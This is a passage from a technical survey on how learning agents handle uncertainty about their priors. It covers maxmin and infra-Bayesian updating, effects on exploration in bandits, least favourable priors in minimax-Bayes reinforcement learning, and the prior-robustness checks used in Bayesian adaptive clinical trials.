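A second method drops priors that fit the data poorly. In *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007), the agent keeps a prior only if the probability it gave the data is at least a fraction α of the highest probability any candidate prior gave. After 3 successes and 1 failure, the ratio of these two probabilities is 0.43 for the sceptical prior. An agent with α = 0.5 drops that prior and values the arm at 0.67, while an agent with α = 0.1 keeps the prior. Both agents drop Beta(1,1000000), whose ratio is about 10<sup>−16</sup>.

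The designer now has to choose α. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) describes a similar test with a "stubbornness" parameter. A more stubborn agent lets more priors pass the test, and more of its ambiguity remains however much data it sees. Some lasting ambiguity may be appropriate. Epstein and Schneider object that ordinary Bayesian learning makes agents implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments.

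### A plan that the agent later rejects

Suppose the agent must choose between "red or green" and "blue or green", and that before the payout it will hear whether the ball is green. It can change its bet after hearing this. If it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, its valuations are:

| Bet | Before the news | After "not green" | After "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |
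| Blue or green | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

At the start, the agent prefers the bet on "blue or green" to the bet on "red or green". It then learns whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent prefers "red or green", because the probability of red is now between 0.40 and 0.67 and that of blue is between 0.33 and 0.60. So the agent starts with a plan that it will have no reason to prefer once it learns whether the ball is green, and that it will drop if the ball isn't green.

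This happens because fewer blue balls mean more green ones, so the chance of drawing blue or green is 2/3 under every prior. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, green no longer offsets the uncertainty about blue. A Bayesian agent with a single prior never has this problem.

Epstein and Schneider found when a maxmin agent avoids such reversals. If the agent updates every prior and cares only about outcomes that are still possible, its plans are consistent over time exactly when its set of priors is *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every combination of the beliefs it allows about the next piece of news and the beliefs it allows after that news.

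The set for the urn is not rectangular. It allows probabilities of "not green" from 1/2 to 5/6, and probabilities of red given "not green" from 0.40 to 0.67, but it ties them together. If there are many blue balls, "not green" is likely and red is then less likely. To make the set rectangular, we have to add the missing combinations, such as 5/6 for "not green" together with 0.67 for red. The two bets are then worth

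$$\text{red or green: } \tfrac56(0.40)+\tfrac16 = 0.50, \qquad \text{blue or green: } \tfrac56(0.33)+\tfrac16 = 0.44.$$

The agent now chooses "red or green" at the start and sticks to it. But it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice, which was the reason for using a set. The larger set also gives red a probability anywhere from 0.20 to 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

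Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic in this example, but argue that it is natural when the agent forms beliefs one step at a time. For example, a quantity may go up or down each period, and the agent may know only a range for the probability that it goes up. Any such range for the next step generates a rectangular set, even if the range narrows as the agent learns. The priors in the set need not merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, so ambiguity can persist even with unlimited data.

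Requiring consistency also restricts agents that don't use the maxmin rule. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) studied consumption over time and showed that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, recursive planning implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, adding the same sure amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how wary such an agent is of ambiguity.

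An agent can also reconcile ambiguity aversion with dynamic consistency by letting its updating depend on payoffs from events that didn't happen. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) presents two versions of a three-colour urn that differ only in whether the third colour pays 0 or 1. Once the agent learns that the ball is not that colour, it faces the same balls and payoffs in both versions, but it must bet differently in each to follow through on both of Ellsberg's choices. Its updating must therefore depend on what the excluded colour would have paid. Hill (2020) disputes that ambiguity aversion and dynamic consistency conflict, arguing that the usual treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and that under a better version the two are compatible.

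### How ambiguity affects exploration

The more serious worry for a reinforcement learning agent is that a set of priors can stop it from exploring. In the known-arm example with a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent tries the uncertain second arm only if it assigns a prior probability of at least about 0.23 to that arm being good.

Now suppose the agent has a set of priors from 0.1 to 0.9. Each pull of the second arm gains 0.2 on average if the arm is good and loses 0.2 if it is bad, so every policy does worst under the lowest prior. The maxmin agent therefore acts like a Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 and never tries the arm, which makes incomplete learning certain. A Bayesian with the middle prior of 0.5 would try the arm and would usually keep it if it were good. No rule for updating the set can help the maxmin agent, because it never gets any data about the arm.

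Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, analysed such agents in general and extended the Gittins index to them. An agent has less incentive to try an arm when that arm is more ambiguous, and more incentive when the other arms are. For example, suppose the familiar arm's success rate could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 in each round, so the agent values it at 0.4. If one pull reveals whether the second arm is good, the lowest prior at which the agent tries it falls from 0.091 to 0.032. An agent with a single prior of 0.05 for the second arm would therefore explore it only if the familiar arm were ambiguous.

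Ambiguity aversion therefore reduces exploration when the new option is more ambiguous than the familiar one, which is probably the usual case. Risk tends to have the opposite effect. Li notes in *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* that a riskier unknown arm is typically more attractive to try, since the agent can keep it if it is good and drop it if it is bad. Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people try new technologies and products less than they should.

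A set of priors can even make an agent more cautious than a Bayesian agent using any one prior from the set. Li's index for a set is never higher than the lowest ordinary Gittins index among its priors, and in one of Li's examples it is lower. This can happen when different plans have different worst priors, because then no single prior represents the set.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Anderson (2012) measured how laboratory subjects valued the arms of six two-armed bandits. Their implied Gittins indices were significantly below the optimal ones, as if they placed little value on information from experimenting. Yet they would pay significantly more than the optimal amount to be told an arm's true average. Ambiguity aversion predicts both results, because being told the average removes the ambiguity at once.

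Cohen and Treetanthiploet studied agents whose set of priors shrinks as they learn. Their robust version of the Gittins index rates each arm by its worst case over that arm's own set. They proved that playing the highest-rated arm is optimal in a weaker sense than the ordinary maxmin one, comparing strategies after allowing for compensating amounts that the agent can predict one step ahead. It isn't optimal in the maxmin sense because an adversary choosing the worst probabilities could look at all the arms together, which destroys their independence.

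They also simulated 50 arms over 10,000 rounds. The agent started with ten observations of each arm and used a credible interval as its set of possible rates. For example, an arm with five successes and five failures has an 80 per cent interval from about 0.30 to 0.70. With a discount factor of 0.9999, moderately wide intervals reduced typical regret and its variation between runs. Very wide intervals made the results worse, because the agent settled early on an arm it knew and often missed the best one.

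The moderate intervals helped partly because exploring 50 arms takes a long time. Even after 10,000 rounds, the UCB algorithm was still exploring heavily and had high regret. A little ambiguity aversion can therefore help an agent that would otherwise explore too much for its horizon, but an agent that already explores too little will do worse with it.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses sets of probability distributions to handle environments too complex for the agent to model exactly. A hypothesis may describe only part of the environment, for instance by limiting an arm's success rate to between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent can average over some hypotheses using ordinary prior weights and take the worst case over others.

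Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe how such an agent updates. Each member of its set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and it values a return *f* at λ𝔼<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. When an observation arrives, each member changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

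Here *L* is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and *g* is the return the agent is evaluating. The agent removes the histories where *L* is 0 and adds the return it expected from them to the offset. It then rescales the whole set, which doesn't affect its choices.

This is enough to solve the problem with Ellsberg's urn. If the agent learns that the ball is not green, and green would have paid 1, the offset is the probability of green, which is 2/3 minus the probability of blue. Betting on red is then worth 1/3 plus the offset, for a total of at least 0.50. Betting on blue is worth exactly 0.67, because the probability of blue cancels out, so the agent sticks to "blue or green". If green would have paid 0, the offset is zero, and the agent prefers red, which is worth 0.33, to blue, which is worth at least 0.17. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices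 without enlarging its set, but its decisions depend on payoffs it can no longer receive, which Epstein and Schneider's axioms forbid.

Until recently, work on infra-Bayesianism was mostly theoretical. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. As a check, they gave it a set with only one prior, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems.

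In the main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world, nothing else happens. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is a trap that sometimes gives −1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two worlds. All the agents have the same ordinary prior over which arm pays more. "Greedy" agents always take the action they currently value most.

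| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
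| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the correct prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The wrong arm gives 0.4 less reward per round in those worlds, so this regret is equivalent to 99 rounds on the wrong arm, in runs that appear to have lasted 100 rounds. The agent worked out which arm gave more reward and then avoided it in case it was a trap.

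The comparison favours the set of priors because the rival's prior was wrong by a factor of 99. Judging from the regrets, each pull of the trap loses 9.6 on average compared with the other arm. Ignoring what the agent might learn, avoiding the higher-reward arm is worthwhile if the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent with an even prior would therefore have been just as cautious, and so would one with a least favourable prior, which a designer picks to guard against the worst case. The experiment is good evidence that the agent works as intended, but it doesn't show that such caution requires a set of priors.

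A second test has the same weakness. In each round, one arm's success rate can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the other's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Its success rate is at most 0.3 below the better arm's in any round, whereas an agent that always plays the first arm can be 0.5 below. The Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one extreme combination of rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

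They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and the regret bounds still grow in proportion to time. They leave problems with several steps, where traps and planning matter most, to future work.

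### When learning widens uncertainty

Updating every prior can also widen the agent's range of probabilities whatever it observes, an effect called dilation. Suppose one coin is fair and a second lands heads with a probability *q* somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone tosses both and tells the agent only whether they match. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is then *q* if they match and 1 − *q* if they don't. Before the agent learned this, that probability was 0.5 under every prior. Afterwards, it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the priors, whether or not the coins match.

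An agent that expects this may refuse free information. Suppose it can choose between a sure 0.45 and a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Without hearing whether the coins match, it values the bet at 0.50 and takes it. After hearing, it would value the bet at 0.10 and take the 0.45, so it would pay up to 0.05 not to hear. Li's dissertation shows more generally that, under ambiguity, more information isn't always worth more. A Bayesian agent with one prior would never pay to avoid information that it could ignore.

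One reply is that dilation is reasonable because the agent doesn't know what the message means. That is a defense of the agent's beliefs, but not of its decision to pay to avoid the message. A rectangular set of priors removes the incentive to pay, but only because the agent treats the fair coin as ambiguous from the start and takes the 0.45 immediately.

The infra-Bayesian update does better here. Suppose the agent plans to bet on heads and hears that the coins match. The bet is worth 0.5*q* in this case, and the offset for the other case is 0.5(1 − *q*), so the total is 0.50 for every *q*. Switching to the sure payment could make the total as low as 0.275, so the agent keeps its bet and has no reason to avoid the news.

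### Choosing the set

A designer who can't justify one prior may find it just as hard to justify the limits of a set. In the test with two ranges of success rates, the agent plays the second arm because its lowest rate is 0.4, against 0.3 for the first. If the designer widened the second range to include 0.2, the agent would always play the first arm instead. Maxmin decisions depend only on the worst member of the set, so they can be as sensitive to the edges of the set as a Bayesian's decisions are to the prior. The maxmin guarantee also holds only if the truth lies within the set. If the second arm's real rate is 0.1, the agent won't get the success rate of at least 0.4 that it was guaranteed.

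A designer has several ways to base the set on more than a guess. Cohen and Treetanthiploet's credible intervals come from the agent's own data, although the designer still chooses their width. Epstein and Schneider describe a robust control method, due to Hansen and Sargent, in which the set includes every model within a fixed KL divergence of one reference model. The priors can also come from separate sources. *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2021) presents a framework for building earlier sources of information into a sequential experiment, with a different prior for each source.

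An agent with several priors can update each one and average the results, giving more weight to the priors that fit the data better. If the weights are the posterior probabilities of the priors, this is Bayes' rule applied to a mixture of them. Averaging avoids the extreme pessimism of assuming the worst, but the agent again needs initial weights, so it may never try an arm that the mixture undervalues.

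Pessimism doesn't always make an agent careful either. Wyeth and Hutter show that the probability missing from AIXI's beliefs defines a set of priors, one for each way of distributing it over possible futures. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the lowest value over this set equals AIXI's usual value, in which the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent acts differently depending on whether it treats the missing probability as death or as ignorance. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but may end the environment. An agent that treats the end as death prefers the safe action, which has a value of 1. If the end means ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst future still gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky action then has a value of 4/3, so even the maxmin agent takes it. They conclude that treating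 the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to fill it in instead.

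## Can a prior be chosen to protect against the worst case?

An agent with a set of priors judges each action by its worst result across the set. A designer can instead look for a single prior so unfavourable that an agent prepared for it is prepared for every other case. In theory this works under fairly mild conditions, but the agent earns less reward than it would with a good prior.

### A game against nature

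Imagine a game in which the agent picks a policy π and nature picks a prior *p*, neither seeing the other's choice. Nature draws an environment from *p*, and the agent tries to keep its regret low while nature tries to make it high. A least favourable prior is one for which the lowest achievable Bayes regret is as high as possible. The minimax theorem says that

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta R_T(\theta,\pi) \;=\; \max_p \min_\pi \bar R_T(\pi,p).$$

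The left side is the best worst-case frequentist regret that any policy can guarantee. The right side is the Bayes regret, under the worst possible prior, of an agent that knows that prior. The right side can't be larger, because an average over environments never exceeds the maximum. The two sides are equal only under certain conditions, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives equality from von Neumann's theorem on two-player games for problems with finitely many possible outcomes.

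In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) proved a version that assumes only a finite number of actions. Nature chooses the sequence of losses in advance, and the losses needn't come from a fixed distribution. Each of nature's priors covers finitely many sequences. There may be no single worst prior, only a series of priors whose Bayes regret approaches the upper limit. The proof treats each policy as a random choice among deterministic policies, which makes the space of policies compact, so a general minimax theorem applies.

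This gives theorists an indirect way to prove worst-case guarantees. If an agent that knows the prior can keep its Bayes regret below a given number whatever the prior is, then some single policy keeps its frequentist regret below that number in every environment. Lattimore and Szepesvári used this to prove a bound of √(2*KT*) for *K* arms, half the previous best. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 447 instead of 894. The argument shows that such a policy exists but doesn't construct it.

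Goo and Hong use the connection in the other direction to show that no algorithm can improve on posterior sampling's regret rate under the hardest prior. The proof of the worst-case limit for MDPs draws a hard MDP at random, and the distribution it draws from is a prior, though some priors are easier.

### Solving a small game by hand

Suppose the known-arm example (0.5 against either 0.7 or 0.3) lasts ten equally weighted rounds, and one pull again reveals whether the uncertain arm is good. Delaying the first pull of the uncertain arm can only lose reward, so the two sensible plans are to try it immediately or never try it.

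If the prior probability of a good arm is *p*, never trying has a Bayes regret of 2*p*, and trying has one of 0.2(1 − *p*). The agent chooses the option with the smaller regret. That regret is largest when the two are equal, at *p* = 1/11 (about 0.091), so this is the worst prior for the agent.

| Policy | Regret if the arm is good | Regret if the arm is bad | Bayes regret at *p* = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
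| Never try | 2.00 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always try | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Try with probability 10/11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The last policy is minimax. Its regret in both environments is 0.18, equal to the Bayes regret under the least favourable prior, as the theorem requires.

Knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to find this policy. All three policies are Bayes-optimal at *p* = 1/11, but the one that never tries the arm has a regret of 2.00 if the arm is good, eleven times the minimax value. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which applies the method to agents with unfamiliar partners, also notes that a best response to the worst-case prior is guaranteed to be optimal only under that prior.

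The table also shows that protecting against the worst case can increase average regret. If half of all such arms are good, an agent with the correct prior always tries the arm and has an average regret of 0.10. If only 1 per cent are good, it never tries the arm and has an average regret of 0.02. The minimax agent has an average regret of 0.18 in both cases.

Least favourable priors can look strange as beliefs because they can give zero probability to nearly every environment the agent could meet. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) shows that, for experiments that choose among *J* treatments, one such prior puts all its weight on at most *J* possible sets of treatment effects. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses a two-period experiment in which the only least favourable prior allows just two effects, equal in size and opposite in sign. *Treatment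 Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds a similar prior by guessing its form, deriving the Bayes-optimal rule and then checking that this rule is minimax. The worst-case guarantee still holds under these priors because the minimax policy's regret is no higher in the environments they leave out than in those they include.

### Regret or reward?

If nature tried to minimize the agent's reward in this game, it would always make the uncertain arm bad, and the agent would never try it, just as under maxmin expected utility. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out that nature could go further and choose a world where every reward is zero, so that nothing the agent does matters. Scoring nature by regret avoids this problem because an oracle would also earn nothing in that world, so the regret would be zero.

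Minimizing worst-case regret works less well when there are traps, as in the lever example, where the first pull fixes all later rewards at 1 or at 0. Pulling a bad lever causes as much regret as ignoring a good one, so the least favourable prior gives each world a probability of one half. A minimax-regret policy is to toss a coin and pull the lever immediately if the coin lands heads. If the lever is bad, the agent then has a one-half chance of ruin. Maximizing the worst-case reward would keep the agent away from the lever. A designer who fears ruin more than a missed opportunity may therefore prefer that objective, provided the set of worlds contains no hopeless ones.

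### Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning

A game has a value if the minimax equality holds, meaning that neither player gains from seeing the other's choice first. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved the equality for Bayes regret when there are finitely many MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed horizon. The agent must be able to randomize. In the ten-round game, the best deterministic policy is to always try the arm, and its worst-case regret is 0.20, compared with 0.18 when the agent can randomize, so the equality fails for deterministic policies. They conjecture that this is generally the case, and leave open whether the equality holds for continuous families of priors such as the Dirichlet.

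The equality can also fail if regret is measured against a Bayesian agent that knows nature's prior, rather than against an oracle that knows the MDP. Under this definition, an agent that sees the prior before choosing its policy has no regret, but an agent that must choose first has some regret under the worst prior if two of the MDPs have no optimal policy in common. Both definitions still lead to the same minimax policy, because the worst prior for any fixed policy puts all its weight on one MDP, where the two kinds of regret are equal.

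For a finite set of MDPs, Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm finds the least favourable prior by repeatedly discarding priors that can't be it. In the ten-round game, the search could start at *p* = 0.5. The Bayes-optimal plan there is to try the arm, and its regret, 0.2(1 − *p*), falls as *p* rises, so the algorithm discards everything above 0.5. It does the same at 0.25 and 0.125. At 0.0625 the best plan is never to try the arm, and its regret, 2*p*, falls as *p* falls, so the algorithm discards everything below 0.0625. Ten cuts leave an interval about 0.001 wide around 0.091. With more MDPs, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. The minimax policy is a mixture of the policies that are optimal at the final prior. The method needs a Bayes-optimal policy for every prior it tests, which limits it to small problems.

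For larger problems, they use gradient descent-ascent. The algorithm samples MDPs from the current prior, adjusts the policy to lower its regret, then adjusts the prior to raise it. With finitely many MDPs, the second step shifts weight towards those where the policy has the most regret, and the method provably reaches an approximate stationary point. It has no guarantee for Dirichlet priors and general parametrized policies.

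Their experiments start with Bernoulli bandits and independent Beta priors. For two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both arms, so the uniform prior is close to the worst case. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst prior was more concentrated around one half. In each case, it was the same for every arm. *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit* (2017) explains this symmetry for two arms with normally distributed rewards. Swapping the arms in a prior doesn't change its Bayes regret, and averaging two priors with equal Bayes regret never lowers it, so averaging a worst-case prior with its swapped version gives a worst-case prior that is the same for both arms.

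In a set of 16 MDPs with a horizon of five steps, the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. In their last experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used MDPs with five states and 1,000 steps, and learned policies by gradient descent-ascent. They compared the minimax policy with learned best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst-case prior. The minimax policy was the most robust overall across six test distributions, one of which contained only the five-state chain. These are small problems, and the last result comes from a setting where the game may have no value.

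### Moving the prior only so far

Preparing for every possible prior makes no use of what the designer knows. In *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025) keep a baseline prior μ and let an adversary replace it with any prior ν whose KL divergence *D*(ν‖μ) is at most δ. Their method, DRBC, applies to systems that change continuously under random noise. The adversary chooses the prior once, at the start, whereas in standard robust control it can choose a new worst case at every moment, which makes policies very pessimistic.

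Let *Z*<sub>π</sub>(θ) be the expected reward of policy π in environment θ. Their duality theorem turns the search over all permitted priors into a search over one number λ:

$$\min_{\nu:\,D(\nu\|\mu)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_\nu[Z_\pi(\theta)] = \sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\delta - \lambda\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{-Z_\pi(\theta)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst prior is found by multiplying each environment's original weight by e<sup>−Z/λ</sup> and rescaling, which shifts weight toward environments where the policy earns little. A larger δ makes λ smaller and the shift stronger.

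In the ten-round game, trying the arm earns 7 on average if it is good and 4.8 if it is bad, and never trying it earns 5. With a baseline of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the optimal λ is about 2.3 and the adversary lowers the probability of a good arm to 0.28. Trying the arm then earns 5.42 on average, so the agent still tries it and loses nothing if the baseline was right. Once δ exceeds 0.39, the adversary can push the probability below 0.091, and the agent stops trying the arm. If the baseline was right, the agent then earns 5 on average instead of 5.9.

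This method protects only against a prior that is too optimistic about the policy. If the baseline gives a good arm a probability of 0.05, the agent never tries it, whatever the value of δ, because an adversary that minimizes reward makes the prior even more pessimistic. A KL limit also prevents the adversary from giving weight to an environment that the baseline excludes. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a related portfolio method that avoids this restriction by using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move.

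Because the adversary is limited to one move, the agent can no longer plan backwards from the end with a Bellman equation. It commits to a plan at the start. The plan responds to data, but solving the robust problem again later might give a different plan. The DRBC algorithm finds the plan by alternating between estimating λ by simulation and improving the policy with λ fixed.

In one test, a controller had to keep a ten-dimensional system near zero at low cost without knowing ten parameters of its dynamics. The prior assumed a standard deviation of 1.0 for each parameter, twice the true value. A conventional controller, which estimated the parameters from one trajectory and then treated them as exact, fell short of an oracle by 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.0 because it occasionally failed badly. DRBC fell short by 0.8 with δ = 0.01 and by 1.3 with δ = 0.1, each with a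 standard deviation of 1.3. The test didn't include an ordinary Bayesian controller with the same prior, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

A simulated investment problem allows that comparison. The investor didn't know a stock's average growth rate and considered five possible values. With the correct prior, a Bayesian investor had a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, relative to its variability) of 1.05. With a wrong prior, the ratio fell to 0.68, while DRBC achieved 0.94 with the same prior.

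This improvement is larger than the theory can easily explain. With δ = 0.001, the adversary can change the probability of any event by at most about 0.02, but the wrong prior was off by as much as 0.55. A shift that small should hardly affect the policy, yet δ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 gave nearly identical results. The cause may be numerical. The published algorithm applies a softmax function to the prior weights after every step, which makes them more equal, and equal weights happen to be closer to the correct prior than the wrong prior was.

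The designer still has to choose δ, which Blanchet and colleagues call "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific choice". For a test on real stocks, they set δ to 0.15, the average shift in the distribution that they estimated from past data. With two different baselines, DRBC had average Sharpe ratios of 0.82 and 1.15, compared with 0.49 and 0.66 for the Bayesian investor and about −0.2 for standard robust control. The test used only the 326 stocks that stayed in the S&P 500 from 2015 to 2024, which leaves out companies that dropped out of the index. None of the simulations tested DRBC with a correct prior, so they don't measure how much performance is lost by adding the protection when the prior is right.

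### A new worst case in every round

An agent can also do without a lasting prior. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, have it compute a new "algorithmic belief" in each round. This is a joint distribution ν over environments and best arms, chosen to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret this round}] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{information gained}] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D(\nu_{\text{best arm}}\,\|\,q).$$

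Here *q* contains the agent's current probabilities that each arm is best, ν<sub>best arm</sub> contains those under the new belief, and η is a learning rate. The new belief describes a world where the agent loses a lot and learns little, but its probabilities that each arm is best stay close to *q*. The agent plays an arm, applies Bayes' rule to this belief and keeps only the resulting probabilities that each arm is best. In the version called Adaptive Posterior Sampling (APS), the agent plays each arm with its current probability of being best, as in Thompson sampling.

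For success-or-failure rewards, a close approximation has a simple formula. If the agent plays an arm that had probability *q*, the arm's new probability is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta/q}} \ \text{after a success}, \qquad \frac{1-e^{\eta}}{1-e^{\eta/q}} \ \text{after a failure},$$

and the other arms share the rest in their old proportions. With η = 0.1, a success moves an arm from 0.50 to 0.525, but it moves a rarely played arm from 0.05 to 0.11.

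The information terms added to the objective also help with the ties between best replies that made the least favourable prior insufficient in the ten-round game. Xu and Zeevi treat the rule for updating the probabilities as the agent's move. With these terms, each belief has only one best reply, so the best reply to the worst belief is minimax.

With a suitable η, the frequentist regret of this algorithm is at most

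$$2\sqrt{2(K+2)\,T\log K},$$

even if an adversary chooses the rewards. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 471. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) keeps ordinary Thompson sampling and designs its prior as a "strong" adversary, against which every algorithm has the same expected regret. The sampler then reaches the minimax rate if its additional regret on the actual data is of the same order.

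APS can't benefit much from a good prior, because it starts with equal probabilities and learns slowly. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the theorem sets η to about 0.003. The probabilities then change so slowly that the agent loses roughly 240 units of reward if the second arm in the known-arm example is good. The Thompson sampler lost only about 60, even when it gave the good arm a prior probability of just 0.05.

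Xu and Zeevi's experiments used much larger learning rates than the theorem's, chosen after some initial tuning. In a 16-armed bandit with fixed success rates, APS did better than UCB and about as well as Thompson sampling. In another test, the rewards came from the brightness along 16 horizontal lines of a Jackson Pollock painting, and APS had lower regret than EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards. When the success rates changed every 1,000 rounds, APS roughly matched a Thompson sampler that was given the restart times. But for 16 arms and the painting's 2,000 rounds, the theorem's η is about 0.006, and the experiment used values from 0.1 to 5, so the stated bound doesn't cover those runs.

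Xu and Zeevi extend the method to reinforcement learning with beliefs over a finite class of models. Their regret bound has one term for how hard the class is to explore and another that grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The bound does not depend on prior weights, so a model a designer would have thought very unlikely counts the same as any other. The true environment must still be in the class.

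## How do clinical trials guard adaptive designs against a wrong prior?

Exploration in a clinical trial can mean giving a patient the worse treatment. A company that tests a drug also has to convince a regulator, which may not share its prior. The usual safeguard is to test the design without assuming that the prior is right. Statisticians assume a true treatment effect, work out how the trial would perform, and repeat this for other effects. The results are called the design's operating characteristics. Like frequentist regret, they describe performance in one fixed environment at a time.

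### Looking at the data early

A conventional trial randomizes a set number of patients between treatments and analyses the results once, at the end. A Bayesian adaptive trial can change while it is running. At each interim analysis, the statisticians update the posterior for the treatment effect. A stopping rule may then end the trial for success if a benefit is very probable, or for futility if success has become unlikely. With response-adaptive randomization, new patients have a higher chance of receiving the treatment that has done better so far.

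These features make error rates hard to derive by formula, so designers usually simulate them:

1. They choose a true effect, such as zero.
2. They generate imaginary patients one after another and apply the prior, the interim looks and the allocation rule exactly as planned.
3. They record whether the trial declared success and how its patients fared.
4. They repeat this thousands of times, then start again with a different effect.

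If the drug has no effect, the share of simulated trials that declare success is the false-positive rate, or type I error rate. If the drug works, that share is the trial's power. The average number of patients who do well measures how much the trial benefits its participants.

Interim analyses can raise the false-positive rate even when the prior is neutral. Suppose a trial declares success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.975. With a flat prior and one analysis, the trial would declare a useless drug successful 2.5 per cent of the time. If it applies the same rule after 50 patients and again after 100, the rate rises to about 4.2 per cent, because there are two chances for random variation to push the result over the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.985 at both analyses brings the rate back to 2.5 per cent.

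The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes another remedy, which is to keep the threshold and use a sceptical prior. In the two-look trial, a prior centred on no effect and carrying as much information as data from 25 patients lowers the false-positive rate to about 1.9 per cent. The prior has the most influence at the early look, when there is little trial data to outweigh it.

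### A prior worth 25 patients

A prior that favours the drug has the opposite effect. Suppose a trial measures a drug's effect in 100 patients, in units of one standard deviation, and analyses the results once. An earlier trial with 25 patients found an average effect of 0.3, and the company uses that result as its prior. If the new patients' average is *x̄*, the posterior mean is (100*x̄* + 25 × 0.3)/125 and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√125. The probability of a benefit exceeds 0.975 if

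$$\frac{100\,\bar x + 7.5}{\sqrt{125}} > 1.96, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \bar x > 0.144.$$

Without the prior, *x̄* would have to exceed 0.196. If the drug does nothing, *x̄* exceeds 0.144 by chance 7.5 per cent of the time, three times the usual false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. But if the true effect is 0.3, the prior raises the trial's power from 85 to 94 per cent. The prior would have even more influence at an early look. After 50 patients, the false-positive rate at that look alone would be 9 per cent.

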